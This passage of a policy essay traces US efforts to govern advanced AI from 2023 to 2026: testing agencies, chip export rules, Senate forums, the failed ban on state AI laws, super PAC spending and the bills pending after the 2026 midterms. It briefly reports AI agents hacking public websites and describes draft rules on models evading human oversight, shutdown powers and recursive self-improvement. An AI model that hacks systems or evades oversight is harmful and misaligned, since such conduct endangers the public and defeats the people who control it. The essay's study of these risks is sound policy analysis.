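The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep its lead role in testing, but intelligence agencies wanted the job. CAISI's staff do not necessarily have access to the classified information needed to judge some risks. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. Commerce has only a consulting role, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

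Specialists whose contacts were at CAISI now needed to know people at the Treasury and the NSA, where outsiders find it much harder to follow the work. In July the government was negotiating the voluntary standards with AI companies (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). It finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It still had not published the framework on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Independent experts could not check whether the tests were any good, although the companies had a chance to bargain over the terms.

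Later in September, Trump met with the heads of leading AI companies after a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, over which OpenAI faces a lawsuit. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a statement promising stronger internal controls, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce these promises.

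The Center for AI Policy had also proposed independent audits, but its plan included a government office that could block a model. As Klein predicted, an incident brought attention to an existing proposal, but the companies agreed only to a version without penalties.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could still rent them in data centers in other countries. In 2023 researchers at CSET published options for closing this gap. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule requiring a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also required licenses to sell such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final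 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule restored earlier license requirements for several other groups of countries.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS itself, had written the rule and directed its release. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used a power under a 2018 law to skip the usual public comment period. Anyone who wanted to influence the text therefore had to reach its drafters before the rule became public.

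No public document connects CSET's 2023 work to the rule, and there are other plausible explanations. Officials were worried about smuggling and expected Congress to investigate their handling of it.

### What lasted

Experts can influence the executive branch quickly because a few people can write a policy in private and need only the president's approval. A new president can drop the policy just as easily, and so can the same president after a phone call from someone who opposes it.

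| Measure | Began | Form | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on China | October 2022 | Regulation | Loosened in 2025, extended in 2026 |
| Biden's AI order | October 2023 | Executive order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI testing center | November 2023 | Office in the Commerce Department | Renamed in 2025, still testing models |
| AI diffusion rule, on chip sales worldwide | January 2025 | Regulation | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
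| Early government access to models | June 2026 | Executive order | Voluntary, with terms still secret in September |

The diffusion rule and the 2022 chip controls were both Commerce Department regulations, which are usually harder to cancel than executive orders, but only the 2022 controls lasted. Biden's team issued the diffusion rule, which limited chip sales to most of the world, in its last days in office. Nvidia attacked it, Sacks called for its repeal, and Commerce withdrew it within four months. Many Republicans in Congress, however, had wanted the 2022 controls to be stricter. Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to similar limits, so American officials also had foreign commitments to protect.

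The testing center also had support beyond the president who created it, since AI companies were willing to work with it and Trump's officials wanted tests for national security threats. Specialists working with one administration should therefore look for people in the other party who might want to keep the policy. But Congress has not passed a law establishing the center, so a president can still close it.

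## Congress and AI since 2023

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI models. It had passed the much narrower Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images without the consent of the people shown, including fakes made with AI. Experts had plenty of access to Congress in those years, and from 2025 two rival campaign networks spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. Even so, the AI safety groups' biggest success in Congress was helping to stop a measure they opposed.

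### The Senate's closed forums

In the fall of 2023 Chuck Schumer held the AI forums that Klein had urged his listeners to get into. More than 150 people attended the forums' nine closed sessions. The first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, along with union leaders and critics such as Deborah Raji. A later session on catastrophic risks included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades.

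In May 2024 Schumer and three other senators published a report that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI but offered few specific rules for AI companies. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy also contributed, because neither the press nor the public could follow the proposals.

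Rotenberg, who had also opposed EFF's wiretapping compromise in 1994, asked Schumer for open meetings in June 2023, so he has some reason to blame the closed ones. But Congress has held public hearings on privacy for decades without passing a general privacy law. The forums gave safety specialists as much access to senators as they could reasonably have hoped for, and no law resulted.

### How the ban on state AI laws failed

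In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money so the ban could pass through budget reconciliation with a simple majority.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had two reasons to object. Her state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had spent more than three years trying to pass the Kids Online Safety Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The ban would last five years, with exceptions for state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

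Critics thought companies could use that phrase to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to save. More than a hundred people and groups concerned with children's online safety signed an appeal asking her to reject the deal. She abandoned it the next evening, saying the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

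One account of the fight gives much of the credit to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group that quickly analyzed the compromise and explained why the exceptions might not work. The analysis was sound, but Blackburn did not cite it when she changed her mind. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had publicly made the same objection. News coverage focused more on the child-safety groups, 17 Republican governors who had written to congressional leaders, and Steve Bannon and other conservatives campaigning against the ban. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the deal's collapse. The analysis may have persuaded Blackburn, or it may have given her staff a good explanation for a decision she was already likely to make.

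The ban might have failed even with Blackburn's support, although the same account describes its passage as certain in that case. If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, opponents needed four Republicans, and Josh Hawley and Susan Collins were already against it. Opposition was weaker than the final vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the ban once they knew they had lost.

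This is one of the best recent examples in AI policy of Klein's claim about trust. Child-safety groups had worked with Blackburn on her own bill for years, so she had reason to listen when they told her the compromise was bad. AI safety specialists had much less history with her and benefited from those groups' relationships. The coalition also had the advantage of defending existing law, and its members did not have to agree on what Congress should do instead.

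### Three years of preemption

Republican leaders failed to put a similar ban in the defense bill in December 2025, and some members began looking for a deal. On June 4, 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, joined by two more members from each party, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte later cosponsored the bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment.

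The draft applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that developed the most advanced models. They would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover models that companies used only internally, including the danger that a model might evade human oversight. Companies that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

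In exchange, the industry would get a three-year bar on states enforcing laws specifically about developing AI models, though states could still regulate how people used them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

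Safety groups opposed the draft at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". ARI had started advertising against it in Trahan's home state earlier that week, before the draft was public. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it did not offer enough to justify overriding the states.

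In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht thought the draft deserved more serious consideration. It would have made the strongest state safety rules national and easier to enforce, and given the government's AI testing center more money and authority. In exchange, states could not have tightened their rules on AI development for three years, a very long time given how fast AI has been advancing. Whether the trade was good depends mostly on what Congress would otherwise have done in those years, and the safety groups were betting that Congress would offer them something better.

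### Leading the Future and Public First

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs modeled on Fairshake, with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

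A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network but barred it from spending the money on elections. AI safety specialists therefore have a rich company on their side for the first time, but opponents can say the company is paying for rules that suit it.

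The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. In February, Public First's Democratic arm put $450,000 into helping him, after Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sides then spent far more, though estimates vary by source and by which groups they include.

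Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had spent $6,463,163 on the race when it filed a report on June 10, 13 days before the primary (FEC, 2026). This is consistent with Stan's final figure of more than $8.1 million for the whole network. An earlier snapshot from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists several pro-Bores groups besides Public First's own committee, which may explain why the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported a higher total.

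| Count | Groups included | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, early June | AI super PACs on both sides | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | $9.7 million |
| FEC, June 10 | Think Big only | $6.5 million | None | $6.5 million |
| Sledge | The two networks | Not separated | Not separated | $21.3 million |
| Stan | The two networks | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million |
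| WYSU | AI and tech groups generally | Not separated | Not separated | Over $29 million |

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. The result is weak evidence about the power of AI money, because Lasher had been the favorite and also benefited from $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg (Fortune, 2026). Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First's own poll had earlier put Bores one point ahead, but campaigns tend to release polls that favor them. Leading the Future also gained less than it might have hoped, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too.

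An observer told Fortune that such spending was partly a message to other politicians. Fairshake had sent a similar message by attacking critics of cryptocurrency. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported no sign that Bores's defeat would scare future candidates away from supporting AI safety.

### Warnings in September

Over the summer of 2026, groups of AI agents hacked into public websites. In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. By mid-September, Congress had at least four bipartisan AI proposals to choose from.

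| Proposal | Main negotiators or sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Trahan and Obernolte | Public safety plans from companies, with three years of preemption |
| Senate draft | Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks, power to block unsafe models, and preemption |
| Testing bill | Hawley and Blumenthal | An Energy Department program to test advanced AI |
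| Shutdown bill | Lieu and Moran | A required "kill switch" and power for Homeland Security to order shutdowns |

The Senate draft was potentially the strictest. It would have let the government stop a company from releasing a model, though the company could appeal to a federal court. Negotiators still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had moved a milder AI bill through committee in the previous Congress and were building on it. This fits Klein's advice to have proposals ready and his view that a handful of people decide each issue.

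Reuters learned the terms of the unpublished Senate AI bill from four people, including two Senate aides and a lobbyist (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A specialist with a friend on one of the three senators' staffs could comment on the wording while it was still easy to change, but everyone else had to respond to news reports.

On September 16 a coalition of 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, and a federal law that left states free to go further. ARI (2026) published the letter, whose signers included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the left-leaning group Public Citizen. Bores also signed, as did Bourgon, who had attended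 Schumer's forum almost three years earlier.

Less than two weeks later, the Senate talks stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee vote before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated that the parties had not agreed. Preemption was one obstacle, because the letter's signers opposed a federal ceiling and the industry wanted one. But other obstacles were bigger, and there is no evidence that the letter stopped the talks.

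President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Republican senators barely discussed regulating AI at one of their weekly Tuesday lunches, despite warnings about its dangers.

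The events of September 2026 therefore fit poorly with Klein's claim about timing. There was a burst of alarm, specialists had prepared, and sponsors from both parties had bills ready, but Congress did nothing before the election. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, points out that the parties cooperate most often during crises, and gives the infrastructure, chip and gun laws of 2021 and 2022 as examples. President Biden supported all three, whereas Trump opposed new rules for AI companies. A more serious incident might have changed Trump's mind. The September warnings were mostly about harm that had not yet happened, and Klein had expected Congress to wait for harm that voters could see.

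### After the midterms

In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a major or even crucial influence on how they voted for Congress. Voters also favored restrictions on data centers in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Some of this concern was about electricity bills and water, so these results do not necessarily mean that voters wanted safety tests for advanced models.

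Candidates backed by AI money did badly in close races. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Before the election, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, but it was a good year for Democrats, and many of those Republicans might have lost anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown also returned to the Senate despite $64 million in crypto industry spending against him.

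Members of Congress may now be less afraid of industry money, but passing a law will still be hard. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) says Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even if all 56 voted together, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans and two-thirds of the House. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy seldom changed while the administration defended it. The issues they studied came from a quieter period and did not include AI, but their finding is a reason not to assume that the election has settled the matter.

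Democrats do not have a single plan either. Trahan plans to push for independent experts to evaluate leading models and for clearer rules on when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Ted Lieu has his shutdown bill, and he privately proposed a bipartisan House committee on AI. Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promised responsible rules that also encourage innovation. In 2024 she opposed a California safety bill stricter than SB 53.

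Ben Ray Luján called for a Senate select committee on AI in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper took up the idea in a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to become majority leader. He also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. Van Hollen responded with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee and mandatory independent evaluations (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

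A new AI committee could give outside experts a powerful ally, as Brien McMahon's special committee did for the atomic scientists. But McMahon's committee could send a bill to the floor. Hickenlooper wants the AI committee to complement existing committees, so it might only hold hearings. Experts would then still have to persuade the committees with jurisdiction.

The change of party has already made some specialists' relationships less useful. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee in January, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is next in line. She was not part of the Senate talks and has objected to any preemption that comes with weak federal standards. Specialists who knew only Cruz's and Thune's staff will have to build relationships with hers, while groups that kept in touch with both parties can comment on the first drafts in January.

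The current Congress also has to finish the annual defense bill before the new one meets. On December 3, lawmakers were still considering whether to add stricter controls on AI chips and were seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun. A year earlier, negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act's chip restrictions from that year's defense bill. Export controls have had strong support from both parties for years, but even members who have the votes may want the president's agreement before they risk delaying a must-pass bill.

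### One coalition or several

Leicht wrote *The Flood* a month after the Trahan-Obernolte draft, when AI companies were about to go public and make many of their employees rich. He expected some of these employees to give money to AI safety campaigns, and worried that only a few organizations were ready to take it. Most of those organizations had chosen to block any early deal on preemption and wait for a better one. They had also allied with child-safety groups, unions and populists, most of whom would never trade away state laws for rules on catastrophic AI risks.

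Leicht thought this made it hard for politicians to try anything new. A member of Congress who cared about AI safety but disagreed with the coalition about labor or privacy might see ARI's ads against Trahan and decide to avoid the subject. He also thought concentrated money attracts opposition, because when one well-known fund supports a candidate, its rival has a reason to spend against them, as happened to Bores. Since a Senate bill needs 60 votes, he wanted separate groups that could talk to national security conservatives, technology-friendly moderates and left-wing populists in their own terms.

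The case for one coalition is that a small movement is too weak to divide its money or contradict itself. Leicht makes a version of this case, arguing that Democrats will probably lead on technology regulation and cannot build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so safety groups should join that alliance and stay in it. If safety groups had supported several deals, the industry could have accepted the weakest one and claimed that experts approved. Phone companies and the FBI gained a similar claim to expert approval when EFF helped rewrite the wiretapping law in 1994.

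Leicht took this argument seriously but thought more campaign money would buy less than it implied. He thought that once a candidate has a message that works and enough support to keep using it, extra millions mostly go into expensive elections like the one in New York. He admitted that he had liked the June draft, and that it was very unlikely to pass no matter what the safety groups said.

Events since then have mostly favored the coalition's decision to wait. Unlike the June draft's publication rules, the Senate draft reported in September would have let the government block models, and the election gave more influence to a party whose leaders want mandatory tests. But neither change has produced a law, and the coalition deserves little credit for the election result. Waiting also does more harm if AI becomes dangerous before Congress acts.

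Leicht's argument is stronger on the next step, passing a bill. The members of the coalition that defeated the 2025 ban agreed on very little except that Congress should leave state laws alone. Passing a bill requires some of them to accept a compromise that others hate. An alliance of separate groups might manage this better, with some negotiating and others refusing, as the Center for Democracy and Technology and EFF did after they split. Separate groups would also need their own contacts, which would make the movement less dependent on a few people's standing with one party.

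Trahan's next bill will test both views. She plans to propose independent evaluation of advanced models, one of the coalition's three requests in September, this time as a member of the majority party. If she leaves preemption out, ARI's ads may have helped, or she may no longer need to offer it to get a bill through the House. If she keeps preemption to attract Republican senators, the groups that campaigned against her in June will have to decide whether to do it again.
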